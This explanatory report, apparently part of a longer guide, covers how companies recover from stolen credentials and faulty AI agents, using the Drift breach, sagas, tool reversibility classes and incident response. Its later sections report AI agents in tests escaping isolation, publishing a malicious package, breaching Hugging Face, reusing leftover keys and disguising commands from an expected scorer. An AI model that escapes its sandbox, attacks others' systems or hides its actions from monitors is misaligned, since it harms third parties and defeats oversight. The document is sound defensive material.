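| 17 August | The intruder copies the text of its support cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes the connection between Drift and Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
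| 26–29 August | Cloudflare rotates 104 of its own API tokens found in the copied text |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies the affected customers |

Revocation ended the access, but it came three days after the copying and did not affect the copy. The copy also contained more credentials, because customers sometimes paste tokens and passwords into support requests. The exposure window for each of these began on 17 August and, for the 104 Cloudflare tokens, lasted 9 to 12 days. Customers had to replace any secrets for other companies' services themselves, and Cloudflare did not formally notify them until 16 days after the theft.

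Cloudflare found no suspicious activity involving the 104 tokens, but they were at real risk of misuse. Larsen and colleagues believe that the thief's main purpose was to collect credentials, and they observed searches of the stolen data for cloud keys and passwords. On 9 August, the same intruder had tried an API token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, but the request failed because the token was invalid. Rotation makes a secret in stolen text invalid in the same way, but it can't protect the names, phone numbers and descriptions of technical problems in that text.

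The revocation on 20 August also missed some tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the thief also took tokens Drift had stored for many other services, including Slack, Google Workspace and OpenAI. On 9 August the thief had used some of these to open a small number of Google Workspace email accounts. Google identified this on 28 August and then revoked the tokens involved, eight days after the Salesforce ones. Salesloft's original notice had asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but had not told them that tokens had been stolen. A customer who reconnected would have had a new token but no obvious reason to search old support cases for passwords.

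Copied data stays exposed unless whoever has it deletes every copy, which the owner can rarely verify. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes how a security researcher's AI agent escaped from its test environment and took customer data from an internal application at the software company WorkOS. WorkOS rotated the credentials for connected services, and the researcher confirmed deleting the data. This case was unusually favourable because the researcher was identifiable and cooperative, but WorkOS still has to rely on the researcher's word.

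### Intruders that finish before anyone responds

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose AI agents search GitHub for leaked application secrets and sign in with them. In one case, the agent began taking data five minutes after it started searching. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos en cinco minutos* (2026) points out that this is a single observed case, and Microsoft does not present it as an average.

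The victim had even less than five minutes to respond, because the agent spent the first part of that time on GitHub, where the victim had no alarms. If the company had taken 12 minutes from the sign-in to revoke the secret, the theft would already have been under way for more than seven minutes. Errors didn't delay the agent much either. Some of its requests failed because they specified the wrong version of Azure's API, but it succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later. A similar error prevented the deletion of several databases in the attack on the storage accounts, but that was luck, and companies shouldn't rely on it.

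Other recent cases have been nearly as fast. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* reports that an intruder queried an internet provider's subscriber records seven minutes after the first detected activity, although Microsoft could not establish that AI ran the whole operation. Because security companies chose to publicise these cases, they show what is possible but are weak evidence about the typical intrusion.

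Speed can make an attack easier to notice. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework to their arsenal* (2026) quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that such tools "trade stealth for speed". One group's password-guessing campaign produced as many as 2,900 failed sign-ins a minute. But slow thieves can do as much harm. In Help Net Security's *Attackers call employees’ personal phones to break into Microsoft 365 accounts* (2026), attackers stayed below 1,000 files or emails an hour so that their activity would look normal. At just under that rate, a thief can take 3,600 files in a little over three and a half hours, while a thief taking five a second needs 12 minutes. If the company stops the fast thief after 12 minutes but takes a day to notice the slow one, the slow one does more damage.

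### Credentials nobody thinks to replace

The attackers who phoned employees also registered their own phone numbers or authenticator apps on the accounts they took over. They could then approve future logins themselves, even after the stolen token had expired, so replacing the token would not have removed them. The Drift intruder likewise added a guest user to Salesloft's GitHub account.

Intruders often collect more credentials after they get in. Microsoft found this in 52.2% of the intrusions that began with valid accounts between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). In about half of such cases, rotating only the credential that let the intruder in would leave the intruder with others. The exposure window ends when the last of them stops working. A faulty agent can also leave extra credentials behind by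 accident, for instance if it creates a new token to get past an error and saves it in a file.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

The five-minute intrusion depended on a leaked secret that still worked. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. More than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

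GitGuardian profits from concern about leaked secrets, but trying a key to see whether it works is a fairly objective test. The sample is a bigger problem, because it includes only secrets that were valid when GitGuardian first checked and so probably leaves out some that careful owners revoked within minutes. The 64% may therefore be too high for newly leaked secrets as a whole. Even so, many owners evidently left a public key working for more than three years, and for them the exposure window depends almost entirely on the time to detect.

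Replacing credentials on a schedule limits the damage from leaks nobody has noticed. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its third-party integrations every week, so a stolen secret should work for at most seven days, and for three and a half on average. The intruder was inside Cloudflare's Salesforce account for about four and a half days before copying the support cases. A weekly replacement on a random day would have had roughly a 65% chance of happening in that period.

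Replacing the token on a schedule might still have failed if the intruder could read the new token where Drift stored it, a weakness PocketOS also had. An intruder who knew about the schedule could also have copied everything on the first day, since the copying took less than four minutes.

### Is the credential always the recoverable part?

These cases suggest that a company can recover from the loss of a credential but not from the loss of data. This rule works for ordinary tokens because a verifier has to accept them each time they are used. It is less reliable for other things people call keys or credentials.

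An issuer can recover from the theft of a signing key, but the recovery is disruptive. Someone who steals the private key behind a system of self-contained tokens can create tokens for any user, with any permissions the verifiers will accept. The issuer has no record of these forgeries, so it cannot revoke them one by one. It has to create a new key and get every verifier to stop trusting the old public key, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with the old key. A verifier that relies on a saved copy of the old public key will keep accepting forgeries until someone updates it, so the exposure lasts until every verifier has been updated. The theft of a software-signing key creates a further problem, because users can't tell a genuine old release from one the thief has signed and backdated unless there is an independent record of when each signature was made.

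Replacing an encryption key can protect data that a thief has already copied, but only if the company destroys every copy of the old key before the thief gets one. Suppose a thief copies an encrypted database in January and finds the key in an agent's configuration file in June. The company can encrypt its own copy again with a new key, but the old key still opens the thief's copy, because decryption happens on the thief's computer and no verifier can refuse it. If the company had changed keys in March and destroyed every copy of the old one, the thief would have found only the new key in June, and it would not open the January copy.

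A company can revoke a stolen fingerprint by deleting the stored print and no longer accepting that finger, but it can't give the employee a new one. The same print may open other systems that the company doesn't control. A thief still has to fool a sensor, which makes a stolen print harder to use than a stolen token. An agent doesn't sign in with a fingerprint, but its reach may include a personnel database that stores employees' fingerprints.

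Replacing even an ordinary password can be disruptive if many services use it. If twelve services share one database password and the company changes it without updating them, all twelve lose access at once. GitGuardian therefore advises teams to find out which applications depend on a credential before they rotate it. The Drift response also caused disruption. Salesforce blocked Drift on 28 August, and the integration between Salesforce and Salesloft did not return until 7 September.

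A company can avoid an outage by keeping the old password valid alongside the new one while it updates the services, but the intruder can then keep using the old password too. At five actions a second, a 30-minute overlap allows 9,000 more actions. If each does $1 of damage and the outage from an immediate cutoff would cost $5,000, the company should accept the outage. It can face this choice less often by recording in advance which services use each credential, for example in the permission graph it drew to estimate the agent's reach.

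## Which effects can be undone

Replacing a credential leaves sent emails and deleted files as they are, so the company needs another remedy for those, if one exists.

An effect is reversible if someone can fully restore the earlier state, for example by taking a file out of the recycle bin. It is compensable if nobody can erase it but a later action can offset it at a bounded cost, for example by cancelling a mistaken booking for a fee. It is irreversible if neither is possible. These terms don't measure the harm done in the meantime, as when PocketOS's customers spent a Saturday without their bookings.

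### Sagas

Database researchers worked on this problem decades before AI agents existed. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. If a bank transfer fails after the money has left one account but before it reaches the other, the database uses its log to restore the first account. Until the transaction commits (becomes permanent), the database usually blocks other programs from the affected records. This works well for a transfer that takes milliseconds, but a transaction that takes hours would keep those programs waiting.

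*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. Each step commits when it finishes, so other programs can use the records straight away. The database guarantees that if the saga can't be completed, it will run compensating transactions to make up for the steps that committed. For example, if a travel agency's program books a flight and a hotel but then finds that no rental car is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

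The disadvantage is that other people can act on half-finished work. While the agency held the seat, the airline may have turned another customer away, and the cancellation does not bring that customer back. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) therefore go a little too far when they write in *ACTA*, a formal treatment of sagas, that compensating transactions nullify the effects of the completed steps.

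*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives an example in which cancelling a reservation doesn't undo all its effects. A flight has 100 seats, of which customers have reserved 95, and the airline has rejected 10 requests. One customer reserves the last five seats. Another asks for three and is rejected, and then the first customer cancels. The flight ends up with 95 reserved seats and 11 rejections. Without the first customer, it would have had 98 reserved seats and 10 rejections.

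Korth and his co-authors call compensation sound if it leaves the database as the other transactions alone could have left it. Let S be the starting state, X everything that happened, including the mistake and its compensation, and Y a possible history of the other transactions without them. The compensation is sound if, for some such Y:

X(S) = Y(S)

The cancelled reservation fails this test, although they consider the result acceptable. They also prove that compensation is sound if its operations commute with those of the other transactions, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. For example, suppose an agent wrongly adds $20 to an account containing $100, and the customer then deposits $50. Subtracting $20 gives the correct final balance of $150 whether it happens before or after the deposit. Resetting the balance to $100 after the deposit would erase the customer's $50.

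Subtracting an erroneous credit doesn't always undo its effects. If an agent mistakenly adds $20 to a $100 balance and the customer then spends $110, taking back the $20 leaves the account $10 overdrawn. The correction removes the credit but doesn't reverse the spending it made possible.

Compensation can also fail for practical reasons. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, recommends making each compensating step safe to repeat in case it fails partway through. arc42's *Saga Pattern* describes a timing problem in which a charge appears to have failed, the program refunds it, and then the original charge goes through. The same page warns against sending emails or paying out money early in a saga, because a later step may fail after the emails and payments can no longer be retracted.

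A programmer who writes a saga decides in advance how to compensate for each step. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the company deploying it has to consider which effects of every tool the agent might use could be undone.

### Classes of agent actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the idea of sagas to agents whose users change their requests partway through a task. They put actions into four classes:

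- Idempotent: the action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.
- Reversible: another action exactly undoes it, such as deleting a file the agent has just created.
- Compensable: there is no exact inverse, but a later action can produce an acceptable state. Their examples include correcting a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible: no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, as with a settled payment or the deletion of the only copy of some data.

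"Idempotent" is a misleading name for the first class, and "read-only" would be clearer. Programmers normally call an action idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Deleting a file is idempotent in that sense, but it can do harm.

Zhai and colleagues argue that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If a user's new request conflicts with something the agent has already done, a reversible action takes one more action to undo. A compensable action has a cost that no algorithm can avoid, and an irreversible action prevents the agent from fully satisfying the new request. These consequences follow directly from the definitions of the three types of action.

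A better planner might leave an agent with less to undo by delaying some actions. An agent that waits for the user to approve the venue before sending invitations has fewer corrections to send. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better planner cannot reduce what it takes to undo an action. This is true once the agent has acted, but they also recommend delaying irreversible steps, which is a matter of planning.

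They are mistaken to predict irreversible actions from the agent's tools alone, because how often the agent uses each tool also matters. They define a reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of the available tools that are read-only or reversible, and claim that an agent taking n actions should be expected to take at least (1 − ρ) × n that cannot be undone. If one of an agent's four tools sends email and the others only read, ρ is 0.75, so they would expect at least 25 emails in 100 actions. But an agent that reads 99 documents and emails one summary has sent one email.

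Zhai and colleagues also tested two ways of dealing with a changed request, in 144 runs each. One undid only the work from the first conflicting action onwards, while the other undid everything and started again. A language model rated the quality of the results at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, too close to show that either method was better. But starting again discarded an average of 11.41 completed actions per run, compared with 0.78 for the selective method. Agents that had the correct request from the beginning scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for the late change. Because the tools were simulated, the experiment measured wasted work and the quality of the results, but not harm to anyone who received a mistaken message.

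### Three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes and applies them to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, which are connectors like the one Railway offers.

| Class | Meaning | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0: No effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | 333 |
| R1: Restorable | The actor can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| R2: Compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a bounded cost | 18 |
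| R3: Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | 39 |
| R4: Irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | 115 |

Exact restoration has to meet three conditions:

1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
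3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of changes might meet only the first condition. It can show that a customer's address used to be 14 Mill Lane, but the agent may not have permission to change the address back. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because however well the company prepares, it can't make other people forget what they have learned.

Here is how five common effects compare:

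| Effect | Earlier state recorded? | Can the actor restore it alone? | Unseen by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted private file | Only if a full copy exists | Only with access to the copy | Usually |
| Email to a customer | Yes | No | No |
| Completed bank payment | Yes | No | No |
| Disclosed record | Yes | There is nothing to restore | No |
| Published software package | Yes | Often, for the listing | Only until someone downloads it |

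Whether a deleted file can be fully restored depends largely on how the company backed it up beforehand. If the only copy dates from last night and someone worked on the file all morning, restoring that copy does not recover the morning's work. A backup therefore does not always meet the first condition, which requires the full earlier state.

### Is an email irreversible?

Researchers disagree about how to classify sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) likewise treat a mistaken notification as something a cancellation message can counterbalance. But Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

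Whether the effects of an email can be undone depends on what it contains. A second email can correct the wrong time for a meeting if it arrives before anyone sets out, but it can't make someone's medical records private again. A company that has to give its email tool a single class should therefore choose "irreversible", unless it can restrict what the agent may send.

Once a payment has settled, the payer usually can't take the money back alone, even though the payer's bank has a record of the earlier balance. A supplier that a company has accidentally paid twice will probably return the extra money or deduct it from the next bill, but a thief won't. Even a full refund may not make up for the harm. If the mistaken payment empties the company's account on payday, returning the money a week later doesn't help an employee who missed a rent payment. Waghmare and Sufi therefore warn that having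 a refund command does not show that the consequences are bounded.

Restoring a backup cannot undo the disclosure of a record, because the harm comes from what someone else now knows, and the database itself may be unchanged. The company can compensate the affected person, but whether that adequately offsets the disclosure depends on the record and on who has read it.

### A package that ran on 15 systems

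Removing published software may reverse only some of the effects of publishing it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python software.

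The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated defences removed it, according to a BleepingComputer report carried in AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026). Willison (2026) also reports 15 systems and says the package was removed an hour after publication. He adds that credentials leaked from a security company that had installed the package to scan it for malware.

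Removing the listing from PyPI prevented new downloads, but it did not help systems that had already run the package. Their owners had to find out about the problem before they could check for damage.

Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by the effect that is hardest to undo. By that rule, publishing a package is irreversible, even though deleting the listing may take only one click. If the registry had removed the package before anyone downloaded it, the company might have been able to call the effect reversible in hindsight. But it could not have relied on such an early removal when deciding whether to let an agent publish.

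### How reliable are the ratings?

Of the 536 tools, 203 have some effect outside the agent, and Waghmare and Sufi class 115 of those (57%) as irreversible. The percentage of agents' changes that are irreversible may be different. Waghmare and Sufi usually rate a tool by the broadest thing it can do, so a tool that can run any database command gets a high class even if an agent uses it only for harmless queries. An agent may also use a reversible tool a thousand times for every use of an irreversible one.

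The ratings are also Waghmare and Sufi's own drafts, prepared with the help of AI. Sufi checked a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the drafts for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. Sufi is a co-author, and for 139 of the tools he approved AI-suggested ratings in batches. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not claim that the review shows independent agreement.

The match rate is only 51% partly because the sample included every tool in the two small classes, R1 and R2, where most of the ratings changed. Weighting each class by its share of the 536 tools would raise the match rate to about 74%.

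Most of Sufi's disagreements with the draft ratings were in the three middle classes. Sufi agreed with only 17 of the 80 draft ratings in those classes, compared with 58 of 68 in the two extreme classes, no effect and irreversible. Of the 31 tools rated restorable (R1) in the draft, Sufi kept one in that class and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. R1 is the highest class in which Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent change things without asking first, so a company that used the draft would give its agents more freedom than Sufi's ratings support.

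Part of the disagreement comes from side effects. Moving a calendar event is easy to reverse, but the calendar may email everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi's rules classify such an action by the change to the calendar and ignore the incidental notification. A reviewer who counts the notification will choose a higher class. Both choices are consistent with how the tool works, but a company should know which one its ratings use, because the notification can matter more than the calendar change. For example, it could send an external client to the airport on the wrong day.

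### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

Suppose an agent wrongly edits a report at 10:00, and a colleague adds a paragraph at 11:00. At noon, someone notices the mistake and restores the copy saved at 9:59, which removes both the agent's edit and the colleague's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with three recovery methods. The first restored the whole saved copy. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, then tries to remove only the agent's changes.

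| Later change | Restore whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A different paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| The same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

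Each result was the same for four versions of the test file, which differed only in their characters and line endings. The results are therefore repeatable, but they don't show how often a merge would succeed on real documents.

A merge that removes the agent's edit and keeps later ones can succeed and still leave the document inconsistent. Suppose the agent changes a price from $40 to $50, and a colleague then writes in another paragraph that ten units cost $500. The merge will restore the $40 price but keep the $500 total, which was based on the wrong price. Comparing lines of text can't reveal this, so someone who understands the document still needs to read it.

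### Undoing the wrong change in Git and SQLite

The same problem appeared in Git, which programmers use to record versions of their files, called commits. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool make a commit, then undid it by moving the project back one version. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When another contributor had made a commit since, the command removed that person's commit and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, so the work could be recovered. Checking whose commit is the latest before running the command avoids the problem.

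They also found a case in which Git's undo was incomplete even with nobody else involved. If the agent committed while merging two branches, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. Waghmare and Sufi had rated the commit tool restorable. It may still be, if another procedure can save that record, but the undo they had listed isn't enough here.

A recovery test has to check that legitimate later work has survived, as well as whether the original state has been restored. The clearest example came from SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the recovery procedure then deleted the table along with the user's row. The database matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

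The safest method in these tests was to reverse a single change only if it was still in place. If an agent raised a price from $40 to $50, the command would be "set the price to $40 if it is still $50". If someone has since changed the price to $55, the command does nothing, and a person can decide what the price should be. In the SQLite tests, this method undid the agent's change even when someone had later edited another row, and it left the agent's row alone if someone had later edited that row.

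The researchers could restore the old values only because they had saved them beforehand. The tool commits each update immediately, so the database's ordinary rollback command can't cancel the update once the tool has reported back. Waghmare and Sufi therefore rate the tool irreversible by default. A company can improve on that default by saving the old values before each update, but restoring them won't undo an order that a customer has already placed after seeing the wrong price.

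These were small local tests in which the changes happened one after another. On a busy system, a colleague could save a change between the check and the restoration, and the tests didn't cover that case.

Recovery through ordinary applications may be less dependable. Yang and colleagues built TaskVM, which operates programs through their screens and marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. When a task required it to restore an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded in four of six trials. Two other agents succeeded in none of their eight trials, but they had no restore command, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well TaskVM's command works. Six trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the two failures show that a company should test an undo command before relying on it.

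### How long does the chance last?

Some effects can be undone only for a limited time. For example, Railway now delays volume deletions by 48 hours. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the undo period ended on Sunday evening. Classifying the deletion as reversible therefore assumes that someone will be monitoring the system over the weekend.

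Revoking the agent's credential on Friday night would help to close the exposure window, but it would not extend the undo period.

Gradual damage is more likely than a deletion to go unnoticed until no clean backup is left. Suppose a company makes a backup every night and keeps the last seven. If an agent starts writing wrong prices on the 1st, every backup contains some of them by the morning of the 8th. The company would notice a missing database within minutes, but it might not notice slightly wrong prices for weeks. Keeping some older copies would help, although restoring one would also erase weeks of correct changes unless the company can pick out the agent's mistakes.

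With a longer undo period, the company pays for more storage, and data that a customer has asked it to delete stays available for longer. But for a production database, a few extra weeks of storage will often cost much less than losing the data.

### Who can undo it?

The same action can have different results in different programs. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form without saving it, closed the browser tab and then reopened it. Text in a plain text box came back in their versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a box that allowed formatting was lost in all three browsers, while text that the page had saved automatically after each change came back in all three. They controlled the browsers in different ways, so the browser itself may not explain the whole difference. An agent that closes a tab might destroy an hour of someone's writing or none of it,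 and nobody can tell which from the tool's name, "close tab".

The labels that developers attach to MCP tools also don't establish whether an effect can be undone. They can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but they can't specify who could restore the earlier state, for how long or at what cost. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their draft rating for 118 of them. None of the conversions could produce the compensable class. Because those ratings were drafts, the differences don't show which labels were wrong.

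Whether an action can be undone also depends on who is trying to undo it. At PocketOS, the hosting company recovered a deleted database that the customer could not. A deletion that may have been restorable for the provider's engineers therefore belonged in the hard-to-recover class for the customer. A company should rate an action by what it can reverse itself, and count on a provider's help only if the contract promises it.

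Giving the agent permission to restore things can make more of its actions reversible, but it also increases the agent's reach. An agent that can replace a live database with last month's copy could erase a month of work by doing so at the wrong time. If an attacker controls the agent, the owner can't rely on it to repair the damage, so the second condition has to hold for someone else, with a separate account and copies of the data that the agent cannot delete.

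## Recovering from a stolen credential and from a faulty agent

Most companies have a plan for security incidents, and it usually assumes an intruder. Such a plan works well when a thief has copied an agent's token, but less well when an agent does harm by mistake, because the company will probably want to switch that agent back on.

### The standard response

NIST's current guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), covers incidents of every kind. Applied to a stolen credential, its advice comes to roughly seven steps, some of which can overlap:

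1. Detect the misuse.
2. Revoke the credential.
3. Establish what the thief accessed.
4. Remove footholds, such as accounts the thief created.
5. Rotate any other credentials the thief could have read.
6. Restore damaged systems from copies that someone has checked.
7. Notify the people and companies affected.

In July 2026, an intruder broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a response much like this one. The company removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing others as a precaution, advised users to rotate their tokens and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

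Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and establish what the intruder had done. This took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused to process the log because it was full of attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers. Other companies could prepare by choosing and testing such a model before they need it.

The intruder turned out to be a large group of OpenAI's AI agents. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment it had intended to isolate from the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report,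 the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and copied four private code repositories, along with credentials and some private data.

Hugging Face did not need to know any of this to shut the intruder out. OpenAI didn't know it either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

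### When the cause stays behind

Revoking a stolen token shuts out the thief, but a company that revokes a faulty agent's token will issue a new one so that the agent can continue its work. If nobody has repaired the fault by then, the agent can make the same error again.

OpenAI's agents had already shown this before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents that, during a cybersecurity test, were using the internal service that supplied their software packages in unexpected ways. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several such signals.

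On 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents made the service unavailable, responders found evidence that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day they were running a rebuilt service that blocked the known weaknesses and no longer used the credential the agents had shared. This was a reasonable response to a stolen credential.

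OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again by another route. Three earlier attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed, so the repairs probably blocked some of the old routes.

Neither the new service nor the revoked credentials had changed the reasons for the agents' behaviour. One reason was the test itself. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

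(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The other reason was training. The model behind most of the attack had trained while agents could already leave each other messages, and OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded models for getting around restrictions.

A compromised agent can also repeat its behaviour after the company replaces its token. If the agent followed instructions hidden in a web page, those instructions will still be there the next time it opens the page. Replacing a credential removes the cause only when the attacker's control depended on that credential.

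### Good and bad actions under one identity

After a credential theft, investigators can usually treat everything the thief did as hostile. They still have to separate the thief's requests from the owner's, but the thief's network address or working hours may help. A faulty agent's good and bad actions, however, come from the same machine, at the same time and under the same identity.

A company can often clean up after a credential theft before it understands the thief's motives, but after an agent's mistake it may have to diagnose the fault first. Suppose an agent corrects 5,000 customer addresses overnight and gets 50 of them wrong. Reversing all its changes would undo 4,950 correct ones, and checking every address would take about 83 hours at a minute each. If someone discovers that the agent mishandled only addresses with a flat number, the company can check just those.

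The message board at OpenAI is a harder case because the agents used a credential that OpenAI had given them when they began leaving notes for each other in May, and they did not need to exploit a flaw. Someone searching the logs for stolen or forged credentials would have missed those notes.

An agent's own transcript may be unreliable too. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another. The agents did this because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. All the disguises METR saw were small in scale.

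OpenAI, by contrast, reports that it observed tampering with tool records, but that none of it affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings are compatible if METR's transcripts and OpenAI's monitoring logs are separate records, but neither report makes clear whether they are. A company investigating an agent should compare its transcript with the logs of the services it called, if the agent could not edit those logs.

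### Wrong records that others have used

The standard response to a stolen credential focuses mostly on what the thief has seen or copied, and this kind of exposure was also the main harm at Hugging Face. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or published software. The agents modified one private code repository, but the change never reached the live service. They also put some private data into public repositories, so a complete clean-up also required finding those copies.

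An agent that works on a company's records every day is more likely to change them than to steal them, and other people may rely on the changes before anyone notices them. Suppose an agent sets the wrong sales tax rate for 300 products on Monday. By Thursday, customers have placed 120 orders for those products, the company has sent 90 invoices, and an accountant has used the totals in a tax return.

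To trace the effects, let A₀ be the set of records the agent wrongly changed. Each further step adds whatever depended on the records already in the set:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + everything that a person or program produced using a record in Aₙ

This is the same search used to estimate an agent's reach, but it traces what happened instead of what could have happened. Here it finds 511 items (300 tax rates, 120 orders, 90 invoices and one tax return), although the agent itself touched only the 300 tax rates.

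The trace needs a log of who read each record, but many systems log only changes. Without one, the company has to check everything that might have used the tax rates since Monday.

### Which earlier state was good?

The standard response assumes that the company can go back to a state it trusts. For a server, this may be a clean copy of its software and data. An agent's behaviour depends on more than that:

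| Part of the agent's state | What can survive a restart |
|---|---|
| Model version | Behaviour learned in training |
| Instructions | The sentence that the agent misread |
| Memory | A false note, or a summary based on it |
| Queued tasks | A payment scheduled for tomorrow |
| Sub-agents | Copies that are still running with their own tokens |
| Shared files | Keys or messages left by other agents |

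A note planted in an agent's memory may affect the agent's behaviour long after the attacker has left, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks. A company that restores last week's memory may therefore restore the planted note too. Deleting the note may not be enough either, because the information can survive in something the agent derived from it.

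Shared files caused a second incident at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a model that had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store. They used these to regain administrator control of the package service. Deleting the models responsible for the first incident would not have prevented the second.

A copy of the model is also easy to miss. OpenAI's staff had reported all workloads using the main model's family shut down by 23 July, but they later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

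Restoring an exact copy of an earlier state is useless if the fault was already there. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had this problem on 1 August 2012 with an ordinary trading program, not an AI agent. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still ran an old, defective function, which began sending orders to the stock market continuously.

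While the orders continued, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. Those servers also still contained the old function, so they began making the same mistake. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Exchanges later cancelled trades in only a few of those stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

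Knight and OpenAI each made a repair that did not remove the cause of the problem. Knight's repair immediately made things worse. OpenAI's repair fixed real weaknesses, but OpenAI then restarted its tests with the same model and the same unsolvable tasks.

If Knight had shut down all eight servers after five minutes, it would have avoided most of the bad trades. Stopping OpenAI's agents on 13 July would have kept them from doing anything further, but the copied data and leftover keys would have remained.

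### A recovery plan for a faulty agent

These cases suggest the following order:

1. Stop new actions by the agent, its sub-agents and anything it has scheduled.
2. Settle actions that are half finished.
3. Preserve the logs and the agent's saved state.
4. Trace the effects.
5. Restore or compensate, starting with the records that others depend on.
6. Repair the cause.
7. Return the agent's access in stages.

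If an attacker may be involved, the company should also revoke the agent's credentials at the first step and remove any footholds before it restores anything. If logs are about to expire, someone should start copying them immediately.

Responders stop an agent before diagnosing the problem because it can do more harm while they investigate. OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July but did not begin stopping the agents until 17:37, and in those five and a half hours the agents read 956 secrets from a storage service. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from its new monitoring system is false. Applied to the 19 July alert, this rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, some two hours before the recorded theft of the secrets.

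The rule would also have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders had traced a real alert to a real test, so under the rule they could not have called it a false positive. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the events of June show that an alert helps only if someone acts on it.

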